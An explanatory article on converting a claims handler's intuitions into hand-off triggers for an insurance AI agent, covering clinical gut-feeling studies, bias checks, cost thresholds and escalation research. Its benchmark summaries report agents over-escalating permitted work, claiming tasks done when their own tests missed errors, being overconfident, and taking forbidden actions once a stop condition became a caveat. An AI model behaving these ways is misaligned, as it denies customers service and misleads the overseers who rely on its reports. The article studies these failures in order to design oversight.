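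3,369 of the children did not seem seriously ill on the usual grounds, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. The feeling was right for about one in 23 of those children, while about one in 560 of the whole group had a serious infection. Doctors were 25.5 times as likely to have the feeling about a child with a serious infection as about one without. That figure is very rough because there were only six cases, and the plausible range is about 8 to 82.

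If an insurer's staff handled 600 claims a day, felt that something was wrong as often, and were right as often, they would stop about eight claims a day and find a real problem about once every three days. Checking eight claims would take one handler less than half a day, so the insurer might well think the checks worthwhile, although it would still miss two out of three problems.

The doctors' gut feelings depended heavily on what the parents said. When a parent said that this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high. But the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that an unusually anxious mother could be a source of such feelings, which may have strengthened the link. The symptoms and circumstances that Van den Bruel and colleagues recorded explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The doctors also didn't always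 act on what they felt. At the first visit, they did not refer nine of the 21 children with serious infections, including four they had a gut feeling about.

A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), was less encouraging. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. The doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling in about 20 per cent of cases. Of those children, 1.8 per cent went into hospital within 30 days, against 0.7 per cent of the rest, and their odds of admission were 2.47 times as high. After the researchers allowed for signs such as wheezing and skin drawing in around the ribs, the odds were 1.11 times as high, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

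The English question was broader, since many of these children had obvious symptoms. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at children who seemed mildly ill, as in the Belgian analysis, they found no clear link either, though there were too few admissions to rule one out. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also reports that clinicians' feeling that a child was seriously ill was of limited use in predicting bacterial infections, particularly when the clinicians were trainee doctors. Feeling reassured did help to predict that a child had no such infection.

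The English result is encouraging for anyone building an agent, because it suggests that much of the doctors' feeling that something was wrong came from signs they can write down. If the handler's unease about a claim likewise comes from mould and a rusty hinge, the agent can look for those signs too.

Nurses have tried to list the signs that make them worry about a patient. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) started with 18 studies of what made nurses worry. They reduced the 170 descriptions in those studies to 37 signs and then to ten broad indicators, such as changes in breathing, agitation and patients saying they felt unwell. The tenth was knowing without a rationale. Nurses in various studies had called it a gut feeling or said they couldn't put a finger on it.

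*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2018) reports how often nurses on three surgical wards worried about a patient during one year. Patients' vital signs were normal on 18,727 occasions, and the nurse was worried anyway on 605 of them. The nurses called a doctor on 62 of those 605 occasions, about one in ten, and more than half of the calls led to treatment the patient needed. An agent may likewise need an option between paying a claim and handing it over, such as asking for another photograph.

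The strongest figures come from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. They flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who didn't know the scores confirmed 380 of them, or 77 per cent. The chance that a patient would need intensive care was 0.15 per cent on an ordinary day and 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4.

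Some of this may be circular, because nurses who gave those scores nearly always contacted a doctor or another senior clinician, who could then arrange the transfer. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also couldn't separate intuition from ordinary reading of the charts. Hospitals use nurses' worry as a reason to call for help even when other signs are normal, but it isn't always clear what worry means (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025, *When Nurses Worry*).

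### When an experienced person's feeling deserves trust

Klein admired experts' intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an intuition is likely to be sound only if the situation contains regular, valid cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them, and that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

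Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in an early twentieth-century hospital who had a reputation for knowing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Despite plenty of practice and what looked like excellent feedback, he was making his predictions come true by infecting the patients.

Ward nurses do better on both conditions. They see the same patients for hours and often learn by the end of the shift whether they were right. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give this as a reason to expect nurses to be good at recognising problems. They also found that nurses with less than a year's experience were less accurate (68 per cent of their alarms were real, against 79 per cent for the others). But experience alone isn't enough, since Turnbull and colleagues found that more experienced clinicians reported more gut feelings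 without being more accurate.

A claims handler has good conditions for learning some cues but not others. Water damages chipboard in fairly regular ways, and she can often learn a leak's age from the plumber's report. She gets much less feedback on her sense that a customer is lying. She will probably never find out if she pays a false claim, and a customer whose true claim she refuses may give up without complaining. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of a large number of experiments and found that people told truth from lies correctly 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. People whose jobs involved spotting lies did no better.

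For each cue, the interviewer should ask the handler how she would have found out if she had been wrong. If she can't say, her confidence is weak evidence that the cue works. If she can, somebody should check the outcomes. Suppose the insurer finds 40 past claims that its handlers referred because the damage looked too old, and investigators confirmed old damage in 22. The insurer also needs to know how often similar claims without the cue had old damage. The handlers paid those claims without an investigation, but a surveyor could examine a random 40 of them using whatever evidence is left. The referred claims should be mixed in so that the surveyor doesn't know which are which. The cue is useful if the surveyor finds old damage in three of the 40 paid claims, but not much use if the surveyor finds it in 20, because old damage would then be nearly as common without the cue.

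### Suspicion that follows the customer

The feeling that something looks wrong can also depend on who the customer is. In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, Emma Pierson, Camelia Simoiu and colleagues (2020) studied nearly 100 million traffic stops. They compared how often police searched drivers of different races with how often the searches found drugs, weapons or other contraband. They concluded that police had searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. Many of those officers probably thought they were responding to the driver's behaviour.

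Software applies that kind of suspicion to everyone at once. The Dutch tax authority used a system to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, and one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. An insurer could do the same less openly if its agent learned to hand over claims from a particular housing estate or claims written in poor English.

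Not every gut feeling has this fault. Turnbull and colleagues found no link between clinicians' feelings and a child's ethnicity or how deprived the neighbourhood was. But an interviewer can't tell from a cue's wording whether it is fair. A handler may give a neutral-sounding reason, such as "The photographs looked old", but examine photographs from some addresses more closely than others. She will then find more old damage there, which will seem to justify her suspicion.

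The interviewer can use the panel of six handlers to test for this. Half of them get a written claim with one name and address, and the other half get the same claim with a different name and address. The interviewer then swaps the versions for a second claim. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested employers in a similar way in a 2004 experiment, sending about 5,000 invented job applications in Boston and Chicago. Applications with typically white names received about 50 per cent more replies than equivalent ones with typically Black names. With only six handlers, the test can reveal only a large effect, and experienced people may guess its purpose.

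The insurer can also use its files to compare how often investigators confirmed the handlers' suspicions about different groups of customers. If they confirmed half of the referrals from most of the city but only one in six from a particular estate, the handlers were probably referring claims from that estate on weaker evidence. The comparison can mislead if the claims differ in other ways or the investigators share the handlers' bias. The insurer also may not know its customers' ethnicity, and postcodes are a crude substitute. Still, an unexplained gap of that size is enough reason to keep the cue out of the specification until somebody has looked into it.

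### Comparing a case that went right with one that went wrong

A cue that passes these checks may still be too vague for an agent to use. Li and Zhao propose a method for making it specific, which they call O-I-B-A-R after its five headings: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT.

Under OPEN, the interviewer writes down a judgement that could turn out wrong and the kind of case it applies to. For example, the interviewer would write "For a small leak under a sink, pay if the customer reports a sudden leak and the photographs show water damage" rather than just the topic, "water damage".

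IS records the conditions in which that judgement holds, and BUT records a real case in which following it gave a bad result. BUT can't just be the opposite of IS, because "Don't pay if the photographs show no water damage" adds nothing to the rule. Failures are useful when all the usual conditions were present and paying would still have been wrong, because they show that the rule is missing something.

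The interviewer then looks for the smallest set of differences that would explain why one case went right and the other went wrong, ideally just one. If there is none, the failure probably only restates the rule. If there are several, the interviewer splits the case into separate comparisons. The difference that remains becomes what Li and Zhao call a decision dimension, a variable whose value the agent has to know.

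They also advise describing the failure as a misjudgement of that variable. People who read "we misjudged how old the damage was" know what to check, whereas "we shouldn't have paid" makes them more cautious about paying. The variable then becomes a question about the next case. Li and Zhao call this question a suspension because the decision waits for the answer. ACTION is what the agent or the person does once they have the answer or have openly assumed one. RESULT records what happened and whether the rule needs to change.

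The interviewer needs a claim similar to the £900 one that went well, and the handler remembers one for £850 from the same week. Both customers reported a sudden leak under the sink and sent photographs of a damaged cupboard. She paid the £850 claim without trouble. For the £900 claim, her manager sent a plumber, who found that a joint had been dripping for months, which the policy excludes.

The two claims also differed in other ways. The £900 customer had bought his policy five weeks earlier and lived on an estate where the handler had once dealt with a fraud. So the interviewer changes one fact at a time and asks the handler what she would have done. She says she would still have referred the claim if the policy had been ten years old. She thinks she would also have referred it if he had lived elsewhere, though she admits that she looks harder at claims from that estate. If the photographs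 had looked like the ones in the £850 claim, she says she would have paid. Her answers suggest that she referred the claim because of the photographs, but she is predicting her own behaviour, so it would be sensible to put the same variations to the panel.

| Step | What the interviewer writes for the £900 claim |
|---|---|
| OPEN: the judgement | For a small leak under a sink, pay if the customer reports a sudden leak and the photographs show water damage |
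| IS: a case where it held | £850; wet, swollen chipboard; paid, with no later problem |
| BUT: a case where it failed | £900; black mould and a rusty hinge; the joint had dripped for months |
| The variable that changed | Age of the damage compared with the reported date of the leak |
| The question before acting | Is the damage in the photographs older than the reported leak? |
| ACTION | Pay if it isn't; hand over the claim if it is, or if nobody can tell |
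| RESULT | What the plumber or a later complaint revealed |

The variable needs a carefully chosen name. "Mould" is too narrow, because the agent would miss the hinge, and "suspicious features" is too broad, because suspicion isn't measured in days or weeks. Li and Zhao suggest checking that the variable can take a value, for example by asking how large it is or which type it is. "Age of the damage" passes this check, because the damage can be as old as the reported leak, a few days older or several months older.

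The agent can also use the question to investigate a claim. It can check the date the customer took the photographs, read the plumber's report and ask when the customer last saw the inside of the cupboard dry. It can do this on every claim, including those from addresses that never made the handler suspicious. That corrects part of her bias, but it won't help if the agent itself interprets the photographs differently for different customers.

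Later claims will test the rule. A surveyor might tell the insurer that mould can appear within days in a warm cupboard, so a few spots no longer count as old damage. This correction moves the dividing line but keeps the same variable. Another customer might come home from three weeks' holiday to a burst pipe and report it that morning. The damage is older than the reported date, but the leak was sudden and the policy covers it. Moving the line won't fix this case, so the specification needs another variable, whether the customer could have noticed the leak earlier, with its own question. Li and Zhao want organisations to keep these two kinds of correction apart, because otherwise each failure adds another prohibition and nobody works out what the rule was missing.

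### Why "complex cases go to a human" doesn't work

Telling the agent to pass complex cases to a person, as many organisations would, is unlikely to catch the £900 claim, because it didn't look complex. It was a small claim with a form, some photographs and an ordinary explanation. People call a case complex once they understand it, and an agent that has missed the problem has no reason to think the case is complex. The same instruction might also lead the agent to hand over a long but harmless letter.

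"Hand off when the cause of damage cannot be established" works better because it refers to a fact needed to decide the claim. The agent can look for that fact where it should be. If the plumber blames a burst pipe but the photographs show months of mould, the sources conflict and the agent hands off the claim. The person who receives it knows what to find out without reading the whole file to guess why the agent sent it.

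That wording adapts Li and Zhao's trigger for upset customers to insurance. Li and Zhao also show why the agent has to treat "no" and "don't know" differently. If it records only whether the condition for paying has been met, it can't tell a claim with old damage from one with blurred photographs, and must treat them the same way. The first needs a person to consider refusing it, while the second may only need a better photograph.

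The rule doesn't set a threshold for how sure the agent must be before a cause counts as established, so someone still has to choose one. An agent can also be sure but wrong, and if it mistakes mould for shadow, it will treat the cause as established and pay the claim.

Nobody has yet shown that the method improves hand-offs. Li and Zhao give worked examples, such as the upset customer and a programmer choosing how to sort data, but no field trial. They predict that a trigger naming the missing fact will reduce both missed and unnecessary hand-offs, and they describe a small study that could test this. They say it would count against the method if, for example, different analysts found different variables in the same cases, or an ordinary checklist worked just as well. The computer program that comes with the paper confirms only the logical point about "no" and "don't know".

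The idea of learning from two cases that barely differ is much older. Li and Zhao trace it to Patrick Winston, who in 1970 taught a program simple concepts by showing it examples that narrowly failed to fit. Winston could construct his examples, but an interviewer has to use whatever the handler remembers, and a real claim may go wrong for two reasons at once. Li and Zhao treat a single difference as a goal and accept that people will have to judge whether they have found the right one. Still, an insurer risks little by trying the method, which takes a few minutes per claim and produces a question to check with a surveyor or against the files.

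### A cue that she cannot explain

The handler also refers a few claims because of something in the phone call. "He told it too well," she says of one customer. The interviewer asks for a similar call that she trusted. She remembers one but can't say what was different. When the interviewer changes the facts one by one, her answers don't show that any of them is the reason.

Three cases may work better than two. The psychologist George Kelly, whom Li and Zhao name as another predecessor, asked people to say how two of three things were alike and differed from the third. After listening to three recorded calls, the handler might say that two customers kept correcting themselves and the third told his story straight through. That gives the interviewer a possible variable, though not a promising one, because people are bad at detecting lies and a customer who has already explained the leak to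 a plumber and a neighbour will also tell it smoothly.

Before spending more time on the wording, the interviewer should test whether the cue works. The insurer could pick 20 recorded calls that other handlers took, ten from claims that investigators later proved false and ten from genuine ones, and ask her to sort them. If she gets 17 right, she is probably hearing something real, even if she can never say what it is. Someone guessing would get about ten right, so if she gets only 11, the insurer should leave the cue out, however sure of it she is.

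In that case, the insurer still shouldn't tell the agent to hand over claims that sound rehearsed, because the agent would have to use its own meaning of "rehearsed" and nobody would know what it was. Li and Zhao accept that people can't, and sometimes shouldn't, put all their expertise into words. When only a person can supply an answer, they would make that the person's job. The insurer could have a handler keep making the phone call for the kinds of claim where her judgement of how a claimant sounds has proved useful.

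The Dutch nurses' score lists nine indicators and leaves out knowing without a rationale, but the nurses recorded their worry separately, whether or not an indicator explained it. An insurer could likewise let anyone who speaks to a customer take the claim away from the AI agent without giving a reason, and then record what the claim turned out to be. After 30 or 40 such claims, the insurer could check whether people had been right to step in and whether they had done so more often for some customers than for others. The interviewer would also have new cases to compare.

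## Turning hand-offs into triggers an agent can apply

The handler's unease about the £900 claim has become a question anyone could ask about a leak under a sink: is the damage older than the leak? The agent has to answer this and similar questions on up to 600 claims a day. Ordinary software can compare two dates the same way every time, but it can't tell mould from shadow in a photograph. The language model has to do that, and it will sometimes get it wrong. The specification should therefore state, for each trigger, whether ordinary software or the language model does the checking.

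### What checks each trigger

| Trigger | Example at the invented insurer | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A number exceeded | Payments and promises on the claim pass £3,000 | Software |
| A required fact missing | Nobody has established the cause of the damage | Software if the fact has its own field, otherwise the model |
| A described cue present | The damage looks older than the reported leak | The model |
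| Low confidence | The agent's chance of being right is below 95 per cent | The model gives an estimate and software compares it with the threshold |
| A request from the customer | "I want to talk to a person" | Software for a button, the model for a sentence |
| A random sample | One in 50 of the remaining claims | Software |

The software should sit between the agent and the payment system, so that a model that misreads the limit or gives in to a persistent customer still can't send £3,100. The framework from Cheng and colleagues divides the work in a similar way and leaves ambiguous cases to a model.

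Software can catch a missing fact when a form has an empty box, but when a plumber's report doesn't give a cause, the model has to detect the gap. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well models do this. They removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

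Four models solved between 86 and 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only between 5 and 39 per cent when they had to notice gaps in the facts and ask about them. This was a strict test, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. The share of gaps the models asked about is more useful to an insurer, and it ranged from 14 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better.

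Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11 per cent of the gaps when it could read the task description but not open the database. Most of them became apparent during the work, so the insurer's agent should check for missing facts both when the claim arrives and just before it decides.

A claims office also has an advantage over the programmers in this test, because it knows in advance what most decisions depend on. It can start with the facts the handler asked for in her simulation interview. The agent can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to a question about each fact, and software can block the payment while any answer is "don't know".

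*SCOPE* (2026) uses this approach for written policies, with a model answering narrow questions and ordinary code combining the answers. In one example, the model decides whether a conversation warranted a human and, separately, whether the agent's last reply connected the customer to one. The code then checks that the two answers match. Opening a ticket that a specialist will handle counts as connecting the customer, but giving out a phone number doesn't. The insurer needs a definition this precise, or its agent could treat telling a customer to ring somebody as handing off the claim.

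Customers' requests for a hand-off are harder to set a rule for. In a test conversation from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent works out that the policy forbids it and tells him so, but transfers him when he insists on a supervisor. *XYEval* treats the transfer as a surrender. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also counts a transfer as a failure if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself.

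That makes sense if the supervisor can only repeat the answer. At the insurer, the person who takes over may be able to correct a wrong refusal, and the customer may be the only one who knows it is wrong. The agent could give its reason once, ask what the customer disputes, and then hand over the claim with the customer's reply attached. A button marked "Talk to a person" would be safer, since it works even when the agent finds no grounds for the dispute.

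The random sample is meant to catch problems that nobody thought to write a trigger for. Software should draw it from claims that set off no other trigger, and only after the agent has decided them, so the agent can't treat the sampled claims differently. The customer needn't wait for the review unless the decision can't be undone.

### How sure is sure enough

The threshold for low confidence can come from a short calculation, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) set out in *Act or Escalate?* Suppose that a review costs c_l, a wrong decision costs c_w and a right one costs nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, deciding alone will cost (1 − p) × c_w on average. Handing off costs c_l every time. Handing off is therefore cheaper when

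c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a review costs the insurer £15 and a wrong decision costs £300, the threshold is 1 − 15/300, or 95 per cent. An agent with a 97 per cent chance of being right should go ahead, because its errors will cost an average of £9 a claim. At 90 per cent they will cost £30, twice the price of a review.

This assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) allows for reviewer errors. The paper is about a small model handing work to a larger one, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − c_l/c_w. If a handler gets 96 per cent of the handed-off claims right, the agent should hand off below 91 per cent. If she gets 80 per cent right, the threshold is 75 per cent. The insurer has to measure q on the claims the agent hands off,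 since those may be harder than the handler's present work.

The calculation can also check a threshold that somebody else chose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system for managing blood glucose that refers a recommendation for review when its confidence drops below 0.7. If that score is a true probability and the reviewer is reliable, 0.7 is the right threshold only when the harm from a bad recommendation is about 3.3 times the burden of a check, a ratio that seems low for blood glucose.

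### What the interview has to supply

The handler can estimate how long it takes to check a claim someone else has prepared. If it takes ten minutes, £15 might cover her time, the overheads and the customer's extra wait. She also knows what happened after some of the claims that went wrong, so the interviewer can ask, "What did that mistake cost, and who paid?"

Wrong payments and wrong refusals need separate figures. A wrong refusal may cost the insurer nothing if the customer gives up, even though the customer is left with a ruined kitchen ceiling. If the insurer counts only its own losses, the calculation will favour refusing doubtful claims without a review. Someone with the authority to decide has to include the customer's loss too.

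An average cost can mislead as well. Suppose that 99 out of 100 wrong decisions cost £100 each to put right, and the other costs £20,100 because the agent mistook a rotten floor for a stained one. The average is £300, which gives the threshold of 95 per cent. But the right threshold is 85 per cent for the ordinary claims and 99.93 per cent for the floor claim. Using the 95 per cent threshold, an agent that was 96 per cent sure would decide either kind of claim alone. On the floor claim, that would save a £15 review but lose an average of £804 through wrong decisions.

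Nobody could show that an agent is right about floors 99.93 per cent of the time without testing it on thousands of them, so any claim that might involve a rotten floor should go to a person, however confident the agent is. The confidence threshold should apply only to the other claims. The accounts department can supply the average cost, but the handler is more likely to know which claims turn out to be expensive and how they look on the first day.

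The calculation also treats each error as separate, but an agent can repeat the same error all day. Two hundred identical refusals could bring in the regulator, and would then cost far more than 200 times £300.

The handler can't supply p, the agent's chance of being right. One way to get it is to ask the agent.

### What models do when nobody sets the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions and outcomes. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set of cases, about moral dilemmas, was a secondary check. In most cases the model also received a hint that included its accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model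 made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

All the models handed off less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they would hand off half their cases varied widely. It was an estimated 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100 per cent, which is possible because it comes from a line fitted to the results. This implies that these two models would hand off most cases even with a hint that was never wrong. Model size did not predict the threshold.

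The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's hand-offs to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 per cent). On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 78, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An insurer that checks its agent's confidence only across all claims could similarly miss that the agent is underconfident on burst pipes and overconfident on leaking roofs.

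They also told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a hand-off. At that ratio, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. They then counted how often each model's choices followed that rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
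| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs takes little effort, so an insurer should do it, but even the better model still got about one choice in eight wrong. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. After fine-tuning on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even about films, which were not in the training examples.

That result is less useful than it looks, because the model had learned to read the accuracy from the hint and do a sum that an insurer that knows the accuracy can do in a line of ordinary code. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. When errors cost four times as much as a hand-off, it chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

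Some of the eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was among the strongest by the autumn of 2026. Newer models haven't taken the same test, but Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a related one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, it put its chance of success at 61.7 per cent on average, but settled only 10.3 per cent. It was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances, settling four of the 17 it was most confident about and five of the other 70.

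Unsolved mathematics is very different from leaking pipes, and the model had chosen problems it felt confident about. But models have also been overconfident on more ordinary work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on computer tasks before starting. All were overconfident, GLM-5.2 the least (by 13 to 15 points) and Qwen3.5-9B the most (by 38 to 41 points).

Asking a model to check finished work may not help much either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents reported a request as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Telling the agents that a request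 had failed, and giving them one chance to repair it, raised the share of chains they completed from 51 to 59 per cent.

The insurer should therefore treat the agent's confidence as a score and check how accurate it is. It can run the agent on past claims and group them by the confidence the agent gave. If the agent was right on only 88 per cent of the claims where it gave 97 per cent confidence, claims with that score fall below the threshold and should go to a person. The insurer has to do this separately for each kind of claim, and again whenever the model changes. Where an outside fact is available, such as the cause in the plumber's report, it is better to check the decision against that fact than to ask the agent whether it is sure.

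### Handing off too much, or too late

An agent that handed off every claim would make hardly any mistakes, but the insurer would still need 30 handlers. Over-escalation means handing off cases that the agent should have decided itself. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) measures it with 2,400 test cases based on reports of aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events. In each case, somebody asks the agent to do something, and it must cooperate, refuse or escalate. Each of these responses is right in a third of the cases. Each of the 600 underlying situations appears in four versions, one neutral and three that pressure the agent by appealing to urgency, authority or what everyone else is doing.

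Eight models tried the cases in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Over-escalation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 59.13% | 3.79% |
| One specialist advises on policy, hidden harm and oversight, then another agent decides | 59.93% | 15.75% |
| Three specialists take one of those subjects each and discuss any disagreement, then another agent decides | 55.48% | 28.27% |

Adding specialists produced many more needless hand-offs and slightly worse decisions, partly because the deciding agent often escalated when only one specialist recommended it. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8 per cent of the time, but a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the oversight specialist, over-escalation by another model, Phi-4, fell from 41.9 to 22.7 per cent, and it gave more correct answers.

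The models were mostly old (the newest were from Google's Gemini 2.5 family), and each ran the test only once. All three specialists looked for reasons not to cooperate, and none looked for reasons to go ahead. The agents also couldn't ask for a missing fact, which would often be the best response in a claims office. A low rate of over-escalation isn't good in itself. Working alone, Qwen-2.5-7B never over-escalated, but it got only 41 per cent of the cases right, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

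Even so, a project team could easily build something similar. Suppose the insurer adds separate checks for fraud, cover and structural damage. Each would look reasonable to the person who wrote it, and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound claims. If the errors are independent and any one flag stops the claim, the three together will stop about 14 per cent of sound claims (1 − 0.95³).

To measure over-escalation, the insurer can have reviewers mark whether each hand-off needed a person. It should count the claims that actually reach a person, since the agent's wording is a poor guide. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test in which a redesigned assistant sent customers to a person in 3.08 per cent of its replies, down from 5.60 per cent. The overall rate of hand-offs to people fell only slightly, from 8.56 to 8.20 per cent.

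In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,069 customer chats that an AI agent handled under human supervision on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. Monitoring software passed 44.1 per cent of the chats to a supervisor because the agent couldn't solve the problem, and 8.6 per cent because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors stepped in unprompted in 12.3 per cent, and the agent finished the other 35 per cent alone.

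The researchers compared these with similar chats that people had handled from the start. When the problem was beyond the agent, the chat took 19 per cent longer but customers rated it no worse. When the trigger was frustration, the chat took 41 per cent longer and its rating was 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. Those customers were also more likely to come back about the same problem within a week. The frustration trigger tended to go off late in the chat, and the workers who took over then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. When supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, the rating was 0.52 points lower.

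Some of the difference probably comes from the customers. The researchers matched chats on things like the type of problem and the customer's history, but people who lose their temper with an agent may be harder to please whoever answers. The agent in the study also dates from 2024. Still, an insurer shouldn't rely on anger as its main trigger. If its agent can't establish the cause of a leak, it can hand over the claim on the first day, before the customer has had to explain the same stain repeatedly.

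### What goes with the claim

The person who receives a claim needs to know why it stopped. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how that reason gets lost when one agent writes a note for another. In one example, a reviewer finds that nobody has given security approval for sending a document to a supplier. The note calls the approval a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

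Sun and colleagues describe a stop with four items: that the action is on hold, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what may happen in the meantime. They gave other agents notes that had mostly lost this information, and the agents chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. When all four items were restored, they never chose one. Leaving out the first item raised the rate to 7 per cent, but leaving out any other single item had no such effect.

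The 85.2 per cent is partly due to the set-up, because the receiving agents were told not to let a mere caveat stop them. The cases were also artificial, and no people took part. But when a person passes a claim back to the agent, the condition "pay once the surveyor confirms the cause" could easily become the caveat "surveyor to confirm cause". Telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent or less, even with the note unchanged. The insurer should have both a clear note and a software block on the payment.

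Other proposals add what the recipient needs to continue the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes the original task word for word, what the agent has tried, a saved state to resume from, and suggested next steps, labelled as suggestions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives each stop a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or an authority limit. If half the insurer's hand-offs are for insufficient evidence, the claim form may be missing a question.

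For the £900 claim, the hand-off could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | On hold: do not pay, refuse or promise anything |
| Reason | Insufficient evidence: the damage may be older than the reported leak |
| Who can resolve it | A handler who can send a plumber |
| Allowed meanwhile | Emergency plumber if water is still escaping |
| Evidence | Photographs 2 and 3 (mould, rusty hinge); the customer's own account in full |
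| Done so far | Asked on Tuesday when the cupboard was last dry; no reply |
| Promised so far | Nothing |
| Suggestion | Ask a plumber how long the joint has been dripping |
| Answer needed by | Noon on Thursday, then the deputy manager |

The agent should choose who receives each hand-off according to the reason for it. A claim above the limit has to go to someone whose limit covers it, or it will need a second hand-off. A question about what the policy means should go to whoever can settle it for all later claims. The deadline for an answer should depend on how much harm waiting would do. A customer with water coming through the ceiling might need an answer within the hour, while a claim for a stained carpet can wait two days.

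### Seventy-two claims a day

Suppose the agent hands off 12 per cent of its 600 daily claims. Reviewing those 72 claims at ten minutes each takes 12 hours a day, which requires two people who can each spend six hours on reviews. At £15 a review, the insurer will spend £1,080 a day.

Twelve per cent is optimistic while the payment limit stays at £3,000, because claims above the limit could account for 60 of the 72 hand-offs a day. Sampling one in 50 of the other 540 claims adds about 11. That leaves one hand-off a day for all the claims with a missing fact, mould or a customer who wants to talk to a person. Raising the limit for claims with no sign of structural damage would probably save the reviewers more time than any adjustment to the agent's confidence.

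Even a small daily shortfall in reviewing builds into a backlog. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models agents' hand-offs as a simple queue, in which the number waiting is the previous backlog plus new arrivals, minus the cases people have cleared. If the agent hands off 72 claims a day and the insurer's reviewers clear only 66, 120 claims will be waiting after 20 working days, and a new one will wait nearly two days. If needless hand-offs raise the rate from 12 to 28 per cent, the agent will send reviewers 168 claims a day, or 28 hours of work.

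A long queue also makes the cost calculation less reliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that a review has a fixed, known cost, but acknowledge that it may vary in practice. When customers are waiting two days, each extra review costs more than £15. The insurer should remove the triggers that reviewers most often mark as needless before it considers lowering the threshold, which would let the agent decide more doubtful claims alone. It can also ask reviewers to work faster, though at three minutes a claim they may just be agreeing with the agent.

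The specification also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. CHAP lets an agent ask a person a question with a list of options and a default that applies after a set time. Its example is a customer with two orders who has mentioned cancelling only one. A default is reasonable for small matters that the insurer can reverse, such as which of two phone numbers to ring, but dangerous for the claim itself. If the default were to pay, the agent would have no effective limit whenever the reviewers were busy. If it were to refuse, customers would lose out because of the insurer's backlog.

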